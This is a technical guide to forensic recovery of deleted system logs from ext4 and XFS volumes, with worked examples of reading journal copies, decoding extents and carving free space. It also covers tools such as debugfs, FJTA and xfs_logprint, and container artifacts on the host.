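Descriptor, revoke and commit blocks all start with `c0 3b 39 98`, followed by the block type and the transaction number. In a commit block, the commit time is at byte 48, in seconds since 1970. All three block types store numbers with the highest byte first, but the copied metadata stores them with the lowest byte first.

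A revoke block normally means that ext4 freed a metadata block and may have given it to a file. The revoke block stops ext4 from restoring the old copy in the journal after a crash but doesn't erase that copy, so the investigator can still read it.

When ext4 reaches the end of the file-system journal, it returns to the beginning and overwrites the oldest transactions. Until then, those transactions remain in the journal, even long after ext4 has written their changes to their final locations on disk.

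The journal's copies of inodes are useful for recovery because ext4 always copies whole blocks. A 4,096-byte block holds 16 inodes of 256 bytes, so when rsyslog adds a line to `syslog`, ext4 also copies the inode of `auth.log` if it is in the same block. Files in one directory often have neighboring inodes, so a busy `/var/log` can leave dozens of copies of the deleted log's inode, each with the extents it had when ext4 copied it.

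On a volume mounted with `data=journal`, the file-system journal also contains the text of ordinary files, so the investigator can search it for log lines directly.

### What fast commits alter

Some ext4 volumes have a feature called *fast commit*, which `dumpe2fs -h` lists. When a program asks ext4 to save a file immediately, this feature lets ext4 write a short description of the change instead of copying whole blocks. ext4 keeps these descriptions in a separate area at the end of the file-system journal. Its default size is 1/64 of the journal, or 16 MiB for a 1 GiB journal.

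A fast commit leaves no copy of the neighboring inodes, so it is less likely to preserve the extents of a deleted log by chance. But its records are easier to interpret. One type contains a file's inode number and the disk location of an extent newly added to it. Another records a removed name, along with the inode numbers of the file and the directory.

These records rarely last long, because each ordinary transaction invalidates the earlier fast commits and ext4 then reuses the area from the start. Ordinary transactions still happen whenever the five-second timer runs out or ext4 can't describe a change compactly. According to a patch that Ts'o reviewed in July 2026, scattered writes also often overflow the area and force an ordinary transaction. So the method below still works on these volumes, though there may be fewer copies to choose from.

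### Recovering one log

Suppose someone deleted `auth.log` on March 11, 2026 at 03:12:00 UTC and restarted rsyslog in the same second. The investigator has an image of the volume, `system.img`, and knows that the deleted file's inode number was 262,180.

**1. Find the block that holds the inode.** ext4 divides a volume into groups, each with its own inode table. This volume has 8,192 inodes per group, 256-byte inodes and 4,096-byte blocks. Inode numbers start at 1, so the calculation begins with 262,179:

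- 262,179 ÷ 8,192 = 32, remainder 35. The inode is in group 32, with 35 inodes before it.
- 35 × 256 = 8,960 bytes from the start of the table.
- 8,960 ÷ 4,096 = 2, remainder 768. Two whole blocks come before it, so it is in the third block.
- 768 ÷ 256 = 3, so it is in the fourth slot.

`dumpe2fs` lists block 1,048,608 as the start of group 32's inode table, so the third block is 1,048,610. `debugfs -R "imap <262180>" system.img` does the whole calculation and should give the same block, with an offset of 768 bytes (`0x300`).

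**2. List the older copies of that block.**

`debugfs -R "logdump -O -b 1048610" system.img`

The `-O` option matters because without it debugfs omits transactions that ext4 has already written to their final places. The output, here simplified, includes:

```
FS block 1048610 logged at sequence 551203, journal block 88110
FS block 1048610 logged at sequence 551204, journal block 88131
FS block 1048610 logged at sequence 551205, journal block 88150
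```

The commit block of transaction 551204 contains the timestamp `69 b0 dd 7c`, which is 03:11:56. Transaction 551205 ended at 03:12:01, after the deletion. The copy in journal block 88131 is therefore the last one with the extents.

**3. Read the extents.** The program `jcat`, part of the forensic toolkit The Sleuth Kit, prints a block of the file-system journal. This command shows only the fourth slot:

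`jcat system.img 88131 | xxd -s 768 -l 256`

After the restart, rsyslog creates a new `auth.log`, and ext4 may give it the deleted log's inode number. A copy of the inode could therefore belong to either file, so the investigator first checks its birth time.

The extents begin at byte 40 of the inode with a 12-byte header. It starts with the marker `0a f3`, then gives the number of extents, the maximum number and the depth. A depth of 0 means that the extents follow directly, in 12 bytes each. The first one here is:

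`00 00 00 00 00 01 00 00 00 80 12 00`

The first four bytes mean that it starts at block 0 of the file, the next two that it has 256 blocks, and the last four that it begins at disk block 1,212,416. (The remaining two bytes are needed only on very large volumes.) All three extents are:

| Position in the log | Length | First disk block |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 256 blocks | 1,212,416 |
| Block 256 | 384 blocks | 1,230,848 |
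| Block 640 | 69 blocks | 1,245,184 |

The size field gives 2,900,123 bytes, which needs 709 blocks, the sum of the three lengths.

If the depth is 1, the entries point to leaf blocks. The investigator runs `logdump` again with a leaf block's number to find an older copy of that block. Files with reserved space, such as systemd journal files, can have extents with a length above 32,768. Such a length marks space that ext4 has reserved but the program hasn't written to yet, and subtracting 32,768 gives the real length.

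**4. The investigator checks that the blocks are still free.** The debugfs command `testb 1212416 256` shows whether any current file uses them, and the investigator repeats it for the other two extents. ext4 tries to place new files near their directory, so new logs may be among the first files to overwrite old ones. Even if a block is free now, another file may have used it since the log was deleted.

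**5. Copy the blocks in order and cut the result to size.**

```
dd if=system.img of=auth.log.old bs=4096 skip=1212416 count=256
dd if=system.img of=auth.log.old bs=4096 skip=1230848 seek=256 count=384 conv=notrunc
dd if=system.img of=auth.log.old bs=4096 skip=1245184 seek=640 count=69 conv=notrunc
truncate -s 2900123 auth.log.old
```

The timestamp on the recovered log's first line should be close to the inode's birth time, and no line should break off where two extents meet. The login as alice at 02:14 should match the entry in the systemd journal. Lines from the last 30 seconds before the deletion may be missing, because the kernel can hold new text in memory that long before allocating disk blocks for it.

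If the blocks contain only zeros, TRIM has probably removed the text, but the old inode still shows that the log held 2.9 MB at 03:11:56.

### How long the copies last

The time available for recovery depends on the size of the file-system journal and how fast ext4 fills it. At 200 KiB per second, ext4 fills a 1 GiB journal in 1,048,576 ÷ 200 = 5,243 seconds, or about 87 minutes. In the example, ext4 would overwrite the copy from 03:11:56 at about 04:39.

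| Rate of journal writes | 128 MiB | 1 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| 20 KiB/s | 1.8 hours | 14.6 hours |
| 200 KiB/s | 11 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 1 MiB/s | 2 minutes | 17 minutes |

On a nearly idle volume, the copies can last for days. The smallest ordinary transaction takes three blocks: a descriptor, one copy and a commit. At one such transaction every five seconds, a 1 GiB journal would take about five days to fill.

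Each volume has its own file-system journal, so a training job that writes checkpoints to a scratch drive doesn't shorten the time available to recover deleted logs from the system drive. Unpacking container images on the system drive does shorten it, because this creates thousands of inodes and directory entries.

An operator can measure the journal's write rate on a running server by reading the volume's `info` file under `/proc/fs/jbd2/`, which gives the number of transactions and their average size. Once the volume has been imaged, the commit times of the oldest and newest surviving transactions show the period the journal actually covers.

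A file-system journal that is almost all zeros on a long-used volume needs an explanation. The kernel documentation describes a request that makes ext4 finish all pending writes and then discard or zero the journal's blocks. It lists snapshots and deletion policies as possible reasons to use this request. The operator should know whether the node runs software for either purpose, or whether someone recently recreated the journal.

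### Searching for inodes by their structure

`logdump` can find a copy only if the descriptor block that records its disk location still exists. ext4 may have overwritten that block but not all the copies after it. Investigators can look for the remaining copies by inode carving, which means searching for data that looks like an inode.

*AFEIC* (Dewald and Seufert, 2017) presents a method for finding inodes on volumes with damaged or overwritten central structures. Because an inode has no unique signature, the method tests every byte position against several patterns, including plausible times, a link count above zero and the marker `0a f3` in the right place. On a 16 GB image of an Ubuntu system, a nonzero link count alone matched 47.6% of all positions. The marker matched 0.004%, or roughly 734,000 of about 16 billion positions.

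Their program has two modes. One looks only inside inode tables and restores names and paths, but can't recover deleted files. The other accepts inodes anywhere, including the file-system journal, and recovers deleted files without their names. They tested both on images with known files and compared the hashes of what came back:

| Test | Volume | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied the trash | 2.3 MB | Recovered all the files |
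| Deleted everything, then copied new files | 230 MB | Recovered one old file |
| Deleted everything, no file-system journal | 6 GB | Recovered none |
| Quick reformat as ext4, same settings | 230 MB | Recovered 118 of 121 files with names |
| Quick reformat as ext4, other settings | 230 MB | Recovered 125 files, 52 of them undamaged |
| Full reformat | 230 MB | Recovered none |

The second row is the most relevant to a live server, which keeps writing to disk after someone deletes a log. The good results after reformatting probably don't apply to current solid-state drives, because formatting them triggers TRIM. All the images were small, so the counts are weak evidence of the chances of recovery on a terabyte drive.

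Dewald and Seufert estimate that searching a whole volume takes about 30 seconds per gigabyte, or 16 hours for 1.92 terabytes. Their own run on a 12 GB image was faster, taking 2 minutes 36 seconds, or 13 seconds per gigabyte. An investigator who wants one log can search only the file-system journal, which takes well under a minute. The command `debugfs -R "dump <8> journal.bin" system.img` extracts the journal. It is useful to filter for inodes with an extent count above zero, the same owner as the log files and a birth time that fits the last rotation.

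Ext4 has changed since 2017. Version 3 of the journal's checksums, for example, changes the layout of entries in a descriptor block, so an older program can misread the disk locations stored there. *Ext4 and xfs file system forensic framework based on tsk*, a 2021 paper, adds support for this format to The Sleuth Kit and compares its results with those of commercial tools. An investigator should test any recovery program on a volume with the same ext4 features as the server's before relying on a negative result.

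### Building a timeline with FJTA

The old copies can also show what happened to many files. If one copy of an inode has a link count of 1 and the next has 0, someone removed the file's last remaining name between the two commit times. Comparing thousands of copies by hand isn't practical, so Minoru Kobayashi of Internet Initiative Japan wrote FJTA (Forensic Journal Timeline Analyzer), a free Python program that reads ext4 and XFS journals and turns the changes into a timeline.

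*Uncovering the Past* (Kobayashi, 2025) argues that ordinary timelines are weak because they rely on inode times, which record only the latest event of each kind and which an intruder can alter. Earlier tools didn't solve this. A method from 2007 used debugfs to read old inodes from ext3, one file at a time. The Sleuth Kit lists and prints the blocks of ext4's file-system journal but doesn't interpret them as file operations, and its version 4.14.0 doesn't support XFS. Recovery programs return deleted files without a history of events.

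#### How altered times show up

FJTA also flags suspicious activity, such as *timestomping*, the analysts' term for giving a file false times. Suppose an intruder installs a program at 02:48 and then sets its modification time back to 2024. The file-system journal could contain these two copies of its inode:

| Committed | Modification time | Change time |
|---|---|---|
| 02:48:11 | March 11, 2026, 02:48:06 | 02:48:06 |
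| 02:49:01 | April 11, 2024, 09:20:00 | 02:48:57 |

A directory listing shows only the date in 2024. The first copy preserves the original time, and the second shows when someone replaced it. Unit 42 described a case where intruders gave their files the times of legitimate ones. In a case like that, the copies could show when each file arrived.

New files often have old modification times, though, because `tar`, `rsync` and package installers set the original times on files they create. Unpacking one dataset can produce thousands of these timestamp changes. A flagged program is more suspicious if no package contains it and the timestamp change came well after its creation, as it did here.

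In work summarised by SANS, a security training institute, a researcher tested several ways of altering timestamps on ext3 and ext4. Every method also changed `wtmp` and two systemd journal files, so these are worth checking for changes in the same minute. When the researcher changed the system clock to alter timestamps, the running system showed the new times at once, but the raw disk data didn't change. The researcher couldn't fully explain this. ext4 may have written the change only to the file-system journal by that point.

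#### Limits

Kobayashi presents the timeline as a supplement to conventional evidence. Several limits follow from what ext4 records:

- **The window.** The timeline reaches back only as far as the file-system journal, which on a busy node may be less than an hour.
- **Combined changes.** ext4 saves the state at the end of each transaction. A file that someone creates and deletes within the same few seconds may leave no inode with extents, and two quick changes look like one.
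- **Missing names.** If no copy of the directory block survives and the file is gone, the investigator has only an inode number.
- **No actor.** The inode gives the file's owner but not the account or process that changed it. That has to come from audit records or the systemd journal.
- **Wrong clocks.** Commit times come from the node's clock. If it jumped, the transaction numbers still give the right order.
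- **Direct writes.** A tool that edits the raw device bypasses the file-system journal. The inode on disk then differs from its latest copy, with no transaction to account for the change.

FJTA's code is also new; ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to February 2025. Before using FJTA on evidence, the investigator can create, rename and delete a few files on a healthy node and check that the timeline shows these changes correctly, especially if the volumes use fast commits. For an event that matters to the case, they should also read the underlying copies with debugfs.

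### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| debugfs | Finding and reading old copies of a known inode | Slow for more than a few files |
| The Sleuth Kit | Listing deleted inodes, printing journal blocks, extracting free space | Doesn't interpret the file-system journal |
| FJTA | Timeline of the whole volume | New, and doesn't replace file recovery |
| ext4magic | Restoring many files with names and owners | Abandoned and unreliable on current volumes |
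| PhotoRec | Finding file content without metadata | Loses names, times and directories |

`debugfs` is the safest starting point because it comes from e2fsprogs, the package that also creates and repairs ext4 volumes. It opens an image read-only unless someone adds `-w`. If its `logdump` command stops early at a damaged block, the `-n` option makes it continue. According to *debugfs(8)*, `lsdel`, which lists deleted inodes, doesn't help with recovery on ext3 and ext4. The Sleuth Kit's `ils` is more useful for finding deleted inodes because it lists unused inodes with their times even when they have no extents.

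**ext4magic** automates the method of the worked example for whole directory trees. It reads old inodes from the file-system journal, and *Deleted File Recovery in Ext4* demonstrates it on files deleted within a chosen period. But ext4magic's own website now says not to use it. e2fsprogs has had about 30 releases since ext4magic's last version. A comment in SourceForge's *Activity for ext4magic* traces a crash to two fields that e2fsprogs added to its internal structures and that ext4magic doesn't handle.

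Not all distributions have followed that advice. Debian's *News for package ext4magic* lists a new build accepted in May 2025. An old investigation that found "nothing recoverable" with ext4magic may therefore have missed files, and a reviewer with access to the image should repeat the search with debugfs.

### Carving log text from free space

When no copy of the extents survives, the investigator can look for the lines themselves. The Sleuth Kit's `blkls` extracts every free block into one file:

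`blkls system.img > free.bin`

The search pattern depends on the distribution. Traditional syslog lines start with a date like `Mar 11 02:14:00`, while Ubuntu 24.04 and Debian 12 write `2026-03-11T02:14:00` by default. This command finds both forms for the hours from 02:00 to 03:59 and prints the position of each match:

`grep -abE '(Mar 11 |2026-03-11T)0[23]:[0-5][0-9]:[0-5][0-9]' free.bin`

Text logs often use local time, so the hours may need adjusting. Adding the node's host name removes most matches from other files.

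If a match is at byte 8,194,560 of `free.bin`, dividing by 4,096 gives 2,000 and a remainder, so the line is in free block 2,000, counting from 0. `blkcalc -u 2000 system.img` converts this to the block's position on the volume. The investigator then reads the blocks before and after it in the original image, where a log extent may continue for hundreds of blocks.

The investigator joins the extents by matching lines that were split across their boundaries. If one run of blocks ends with `Accepted publi` and another begins with `ckey for alice`, they probably belong together. The timestamps should also continue without a jump. At about 100 bytes per line, each block holds around 40 lines, so one surviving block can cover several minutes of activity.

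Finding compressed logs requires a search for `1f 8b 08`, the bytes at the start of files that gzip produced. The investigator copies the data from that point and decompresses as much as possible. This recovers the whole log if the file was stored in one piece. If there was a break between extents, decompression fails there and only the earlier part is readable. PhotoRec automates searches like this for many file types and can also find plain text, though it may split one log into several numbered files.

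A carved line shows that the volume once held that text, but not that the text came from `auth.log`. It could also have come from a backup copy, an administrator's search results or a file that someone wrote to mislead the investigation. The line is much stronger evidence if the systemd journal or an audit record contains the same event. If no other source records the event, the surrounding lines can help, because several hundred consecutive lines with ordinary cron jobs and known logins are harder to invent than a single login.

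## Recovering deleted logs from XFS

XFS is the default file system of the Red Hat family, where the authentication log is called `secure`. Deleted logs are often easier to recover from XFS than from ext4, because XFS tends to leave the list of extents in the deleted inode. But the investigator usually has to decode that list by hand, since few forensic programs read deleted files from XFS.

### How XFS numbers blocks and inodes

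XFS divides a volume into equal parts called *allocation groups*. According to Silicon Graphics' *XFS Algorithms & Data Structures* (2006), each is almost a separate file system, with its own lists of free blocks and inodes.

A block address on XFS is a packed number. The upper bits hold the group and the lower bits hold the block's position within it. Suppose each group has 1,000,000 blocks. Counting them takes 20 bits, which can hold 1,048,576 values, so the packed address 3,145,900 decodes like this:

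- 3,145,900 ÷ 1,048,576 = 3, remainder 172. The block is number 172 in group 3, counting both from 0.
- 3 × 1,000,000 + 172 = 3,000,172. This is its position on the volume.

An investigator who gives `dd` the packed address instead of the position reads from a place 597 MB too far along.

An inode number is a packed block address followed by a few bits for the inode's slot in that block. With 512-byte inodes, a 4,096-byte block has eight slots, which take three bits. Dividing inode number 25,166,597 by 8 gives 3,145,824 with remainder 5, so the inode is in slot 5 of the block with packed address 3,145,824. That block is number 96 in group 3, or block 3,000,096 on the volume.

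The program xfs_db, which reads XFS structures directly, prints the sizes needed for these calculations:

`xfs_db -r -c "sb 0" -c "print agblocks agblklog inopblog" system.img`

Most current volumes use version 5 of the XFS format, which adds a checksum to each metadata structure. Each structure also records the volume's identifier, the structure's owner and the position of its last change in the file-system journal. A version 5 inode also contains its own number, so an examiner who finds one in free space can tell which inode it was. The inode's checksum covers all 512 bytes, including data left over from before the deletion. Like the hashes in the systemd journal, the checksum reveals accidental damage but not a careful edit.

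### What deletion leaves behind

When the last process closes a deleted file, XFS frees its blocks and changes the inode:

| Field in the inode | After deletion |
|---|---|
| Size, block count, number of extents | 0 |
| File type and permissions | 0 |
| Change time | Normally the moment of deletion |
| Modification, access and birth time, owner | Unchanged |
| Extent records | Often still readable |

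The change time is later than the deletion if rsyslog kept writing to the deleted log. The modification time shows when the log last received a line.

*XFS_DB FTW!*, Pomeranz's talk about investigating XFS volumes, also lists a deleted file's extent data as "not overwritten". XFS copies only as many extent records to disk as the inode currently has. Deleting a file leaves its inode with none, so XFS copies nothing and the old records stay in place.

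The XFS developer Dave Chinner seems to contradict this, but his example was probably an empty file. Park (2014), in *Hello, I have a question about XFS File System*, asked the developers about recovering deleted files. Chinner replied with a dump of a deleted inode that contained little besides its times, and concluded that such an inode shows nothing about the old content. But the access and modification times in the dump match to the nanosecond, which is typical of a file that someone created and never wrote to, so there were probably no extents to leave behind. Deleting a non-empty file on a spare volume, as in the ext4 test, can settle the question for a node's kernel.

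The name often survives too. XFS marks a directory entry as free by overwriting its first four bytes, which are the upper half of the inode number. The entry for `secure` might change like this:

```
before: 00 00 00 00 01 80 03 05 06 73 65 63 75 72 65 01
after:  ff ff 00 18 01 80 03 05 06 73 65 63 75 72 65 01
```

The lower half of the inode number, `01 80 03 05`, is 25,166,597 in decimal, which is the complete number unless the volume is very large. The length of the file's name, 6, comes next, followed by the name itself. A later file can reuse this space. In a very small directory, XFS stores the entries inside the directory's own inode. When it deletes one, it moves the later entries up, which can overwrite the deleted name.

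### When the extent records are missing

If someone truncates a log to zero length, its inode stays in use. When rsyslog writes the next line, the new first extent record replaces the old one. The old second and later records may survive, but a log recovered from them will be missing its start.

**Reused inodes.** XFS often gives a new file a free inode near its directory, so the new `secure` may get the old file's inode, as on ext4. This reuse can be detected from the file's birth time. When it happens, the new file's first extent record replaces the old file's first record.

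XFS allocates inodes in groups of 64 and normally frees a group's disk blocks once all 64 inodes are unused. Other files can then overwrite those blocks. A group in `/var/log` is unlikely to be freed, because other logs usually occupy neighboring inodes.

**Extent trees.** A version 5 inode holds at most 21 extent records, and fewer if it also stores a security label. A more fragmented file keeps its records in a tree of separate blocks, and the inode holds only pointers to them. XFS frees those blocks when it deletes the file, but their content may remain. On version 5 volumes, each block starts with `BMA3` and contains the file's inode number at byte 56. An investigator can search free space for both values and read the extent records from byte 72 of each lowest-level block.

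As on ext4, the deleted log's inode is still complete if rsyslog had the log open when the investigator cut the power. Each allocation group keeps a list of inodes whose files were deleted while still open. The command `xfs_db -r -c "agi 3" -c "print unlinked" system.img` prints the list for group 3.

### Decoding the extent records

Suppose someone deleted `secure` at 03:12:00 on March 11, and the directory entry gives inode 25,166,597. The `print` command in xfs_db shows no extents because the inode's extent count is zero, so the investigator reads the inode's raw bytes.

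The inode starts at 3,000,096 × 4,096 + 5 × 512 = 12,288,395,776. On version 5 volumes the extent records begin 176 bytes later:

`xxd -g 1 -s 12288395952 -l 32 system.img`

Without the positions and text that `xxd` adds, the output is:

```
00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 06 00 15 80 01 00
00 00 00 00 00 02 00 00 00 00 06 02 16 00 01 2c
```

Each row is one 128-bit record with four fields:

| Field | Bits | First record | Second record |
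|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position in the file, in blocks | 54 | 0 | 256 |
| Packed start block | 52 | 3,145,900 | 3,150,000 |
| Length in blocks | 21 | 256 | 300 |

The fields don't end at byte boundaries, but a calculator that handles hexadecimal can separate them. The last eight bytes of the first record are the number `60015800100`, or 6,597,430,477,056 in decimal. Dividing by 2,097,152, which is 2²¹, gives the start block, 3,145,900, and the remainder is the length, 256. The first eight bytes of the second record are `20000`, or 131,072. Dividing by 512 gives its position in the file, block 256. (The lowest nine bits of this half belong to the start block, but they are zero except on enormous volumes.)

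The second record continues exactly where the first ends, which suggests they belong to the same file. This check matters because the extent count is gone. If an earlier file with more extents used the same inode, some of its records may follow.

A flag of 1 marks blocks that XFS has reserved but not yet recorded as written. Those blocks may contain text from an older file. They can appear at the end of a log because XFS reserves extra space for growing files.

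The start blocks are at positions 3,000,172 and 3,004,272 on the volume. The investigator checks that both extents are still free with `xfs_db -r -c "freesp -d -a 3" system.img`, which lists the free space in group 3, and then copies them:

```
dd if=system.img of=secure.old bs=4096 skip=3000172 count=256
dd if=system.img of=secure.old bs=4096 skip=3004272 seek=256 count=300 conv=notrunc
```

The recovered copy is 2,277,376 bytes long, which is up to one block longer than the log itself. The file-system journal may contain the log's exact size. If it doesn't, the investigator cuts the copy after the last complete line. As on ext4, a copy that contains only zeros probably means that TRIM has removed the text.

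### Tracing a line of text to its file

Sometimes the investigator starts with a log line from a text search of the image and needs to know whether it belongs to an existing file. Pomeranz demonstrates this with a string at byte 9,010,062,352:

1. Divide by 512 to get the sector, 17,597,778.
2. In xfs_db, `convert daddr 17597778 fsblock` gives the packed block, 3,379,370.
3. `blockget -n -s` reads the volume's metadata and records which inode uses each block.
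4. `fsblock 3379370` followed by `blockuse -n` prints the owner, inode 25,629,955, and its path, `usr/share/hwdata/oui.txt`.

Pomeranz then mounted the image read-only and found the string in that file. If the block is free, the line came from a deleted or truncated file, and `blockuse` can't identify the file. The third step can take a lot of time and memory on a large volume.

### What the file-system journal records

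XFS documentation calls the file-system journal "the log", which is easy to confuse with a text log. While ext4 copies whole metadata blocks to its journal, XFS writes *log items*, each describing one changed structure or part of one. XFS therefore doesn't copy an idle text log's inode when a neighboring inode changes, but each change takes up less space in the journal.

| Log item | Contents | Use for a deleted or emptied log |
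|---|---|---|
| Inode | Size, times, link count and block count; the extent list if it changed | The log's last size, and sometimes its locations |
| EFI (intent to free extents) | Start and length of each extent | Where the text was |
| EFD (completion) | The number of the matching EFI | XFS finished freeing the extents |
| Buffer | Changed pieces of a metadata block, in units of 128 bytes | The name in the directory, or new entries in the list of free space |
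| Reverse-mapping intent | Inode number, position in the file, disk location | Connects an extent to its file |

XFS writes reverse-mapping items only on volumes where `xfs_info` shows `rmapbt=1`. These items are especially useful because an EFI contains no inode number or name.

XFS records the intent to free extents (EFI) separately from the completion (EFD) so that it can finish freeing them after a crash. An EFI without an EFD usually means that the node lost power between the two records, or that new data has overwritten the EFD.

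Since Linux 5.19, XFS leaves the extent-free intent (EFI) and extent-free done (EFD) items out of its journal if it starts and finishes freeing the extents within one *checkpoint*, a batch of changes that it writes together. Deleting a small log usually fits into one checkpoint, so a missing EFI is normal on newer kernels, and the investigator has to rely on the inode and buffer items.

The program xfs_logprint prints the items:

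`xfs_logprint system.img > items.txt`

xfs_logprint shows inode numbers in hexadecimal, so an investigator looking for inode 25,166,597 searches for `ino: 0x1800305`. An item with `flags: 0x1` has only the basic fields, while one with `flags: 0x5` also has the extent list. xfs_logprint doesn't print the list, so the investigator copies the file-system journal with `xfs_logprint -C journal.bin system.img` and searches the copy for the inode number.

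XFS stores nearly all its metadata with the highest byte first, but log items use the processor's order, which on x86 and Arm nodes is lowest first, so the number appears as `05 03 80 01`. The extent records inside the item keep the highest byte first, so the decoding above still works. XFS also replaces the first four bytes of every 512-byte block in the journal with a counter and stores the original bytes in the record's header, so a simple search can miss a number in those four bytes.

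XFS log records have no commit time, unlike those in the ext4 journal, so the investigator has to date an extent free intent (EFI) from the inode times in the log items around it.

### A truncated file recovered in 2017

In *Recover file after truncate*, Bennett (2017) describes accidentally overwriting a radio recording of about 7 GB with less than 4 KB of data. The inode was still in use, and the first old extent record was probably gone. Brian Foster, an XFS developer, advised against writing anything more to the volume or reattaching the old blocks to the inode, and recommended copying any recovered data to a different volume.

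Bennett searched the printed items backward for an EFI and found one for 1,363 blocks, which was far too small. Foster then went through the complete output of more than four million lines:

1. The last inode item before the size fell to zero showed 7,115,579,928 bytes in 1,737,203 blocks and two extents.
2. A later EFI freed two extents, of 688,643 and 1,048,560 blocks. These add up to exactly 1,737,203.
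3. Bennett converted both start addresses with xfs_db and found that the blocks were still free.
4. Bennett copied the two extents with `dd` and joined them.

The recovered file worked as expected in Bennett's software. The extent free intent (EFI) listed the extents in reverse, so the second one listed had to come first in the recovered file. XFS frees a file's extents from the end, so this order is likely in other cases too. The copy was 3,560 bytes too long because Bennett did not truncate it to the file size recorded in the inode item.

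Matching by block count worked well for such a large file. It is much less reliable for a text log of three blocks, because dozens of other deletions may have freed the same number.

The conditions were also unusually good. Bennett's volume had no continuous TRIM. Its file-system journal was still in its first pass, with 43% of its blocks unused, so XFS hadn't overwritten any earlier items.

Foster also suggested a method for when no EFI survives. The investigator searches the volume for distinctive content, finds the free extent around each match and copies the whole extent. The copy can include a lot of unrelated data, because XFS merges neighboring free space. Bennett's smaller extent was inside a free area twice its length.

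Foster recommended preserving the file-system journal with `xfs_metadump -go`, which copies a volume's metadata. This copy is unnecessary if the investigator has a full image. Otherwise, the investigator should add `-a`, because without it the program zeroes unused parts of metadata blocks, where deleted names and extent records may remain.

### How far back the file-system journal reaches

In the discussion that Park started, Chinner explained that XFS only moves the markers for the active part of its journal, and old items stay until new ones overwrite them. This corrected another participant's claim that information about a deleted file disappears from the journal within seconds. Chinner still called the journal "mostly useless" for recovering deleted files, since it contains no instructions for undoing a change. Bennett's case shows that an investigator can nevertheless use it to work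 out where to look.

By default, XFS reserves about 1/2,048 of the volume for the file-system journal, up to roughly 2 GB. On a 1.92 TB volume, that is about 940 MB. An operator can measure how fast the journal fills by reading `log_head_lsn` twice in the volume's directory under `/sys/fs/xfs`. If the value goes from `12:400000` to `12:436000` in an hour, XFS has written 36,000 blocks of 512 bytes, or 18.4 MB. At that rate, it will overwrite a journal entry about 51 hours after writing it.

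In the master's thesis *Analyse Journal of XFS Filesystem for Assisting in Event Reconstruction* (Tallinn University of Technology), Lu (2020) used the file-system journal to work out what had happened to files over a period. Lu's Python script locates the journal from the superblock, which describes the volume's layout, then reads each record's header, operations and inode changes.

Lu ran a small test of the script on files created by a shell script and compared it with two recovery tools. UFS Explorer failed to recover the deleted file, and PhotoRec recovered files but without recognisable names or properties. Kobayashi points out that Lu's script handles only small directories and ignores extended attributes, which makes it impractical for a whole disk. The alternative is FJTA, which also reads XFS.

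Lu also writes that the developers removed transaction types, which used to show what kind of operation had caused a change. In Bennett's output, xfs_logprint labels even a simple superblock update `SWAPEXT`, the name for exchanging two files' extents, so investigators should ignore that label.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| xfs_db | Converting addresses, checking free space, finding a block's owner | Shows a deleted inode's extent list as empty |
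| xfs_logprint | Finding a log's last size and its freed extents | Very long output without the extent records |
| xfs_undelete | Recovering many deleted files at once | Doesn't recover names or exact sizes |
| Forensic suites | Reading existing files | Support for deleted files varies |

The first two belong to xfsprogs, the standard package of XFS tools. The analysis machine should have a version at least as new as the one that formatted the volume. For example, xfsprogs 7.3.0 turns on metadata directory trees by default, and older tools may not support them.

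`xfs_undelete` looks for deleted inodes and copies their data to another file system. According to openSUSE's manual page, it names each recovered file after the deletion time and inode number, with a guessed extension, and pads the last block with zeros. According to the project's page, *xfs_undelete*, the program skips files it can't identify unless the user adds `-i ""`. Binary logs such as `wtmp` may need that option. A user who knows roughly when the logs were deleted can limit the search to that period.

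An older program, described in openSUSE's *xfs_irecover* (2008), also searches for deleted inodes. It is a poor choice for a current server because by default it truncates each file to the size in the inode, which is zero after deletion, and because it predates version 5 of the format by several years.

According to a reply on the XFS developers' mailing list, in *Is it possible to recover deleted files from a healthy XFS filesystem?* (2025), the developers have no undelete tool of their own, but UFS Explorer is an option. This commercial program may have improved since Lu's test, so it is worth testing on a known deleted file.

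Several forensic tools can read XFS, including Fox-IT's *dissect.xfs*, the dfvfs library that Plaso uses, and the commercial product described in Nuix's *Support for parsing an XFS file system*. A tool can list every current file correctly without reading the data left in deleted inodes, so it may still find no deleted files. An examiner who reports "no deleted files found" should name the tool and describe how the team tested it.

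The Sleuth Kit's support for XFS has changed more than once. Sleuth Kit Labs' *Extensible Open Source Investigations* lists experimental XFS support in version 4.13.0, from March 2025. Version 4.14.0 dropped it a month later, as the release notes in Sleuth Kit Labs' *autopsy-4.22.1* (2025) confirm. The Sleuth Kit's *tsk_fs.h File Reference*, the development documentation for 4.15.0, includes XFS again, but not every released package necessarily supports it. `fls -f list` prints the file systems that an installed copy supports.

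According to Debian's *sleuthkit* page, version 4.15.0 reached the unstable branch in October 2026, while Debian 13 still has 4.12.1. The page also lists a flaw in `tsk_recover`, The Sleuth Kit's program for extracting files. A crafted file name in an image can make the program write outside the output directory, so the investigator should run it on a disposable virtual machine.

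## What container runtimes leave on the host

A container's files are stored on the host's volume, so the methods for recovering deleted files from ext4 and XFS also work on them. The container runtime also records which containers existed, what they ran and which host directories they could read. Most of these records are outside `/var/log`, so they survive when an intruder wipes the host's text logs. A process inside an ordinary container can't reach these records.

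### A container on disk and in the kernel

A container is a group of ordinary processes running on the host's kernel. *Namespaces* limit what is visible to them, such as other processes, network interfaces and mounted file systems. *Control groups* limit and count the processor time and memory they use. Every process is still visible from the host, and the host's audit rules can cover them.

Kubernetes starts containers in *pods*, groups of one or more containers that share a network address. For a running process, `/proc/<pid>/cgroup` gives the pod's unique ID and the container's ID, here shortened:

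`0::/kubepods.slice/…/kubepods-besteffort-pod7c1e….slice/cri-containerd-5be2….scope`

The container's files come from an *image*, a stack of read-only layers. A kernel feature called overlayfs merges these layers with the container's writable layer, so the container's processes see one file system. Red Hat's *Forensics in the age of containers* calls this a great advantage for investigators, because the writable layer contains only what changed after the container started.

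Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes how the kernel records each kind of change:

| Change in the container | Entry in the writable layer |
|---|---|
| New file | The file itself |
| Changed file from the image | A complete copy, which the kernel makes before the first write |
| Deleted file from the image | A *whiteout*: a character device numbered 0/0, or an empty file with the attribute `trusted.overlay.whiteout` |
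| Replaced directory from the image | A directory with the attribute `trusted.overlay.opaque` set to `y` |

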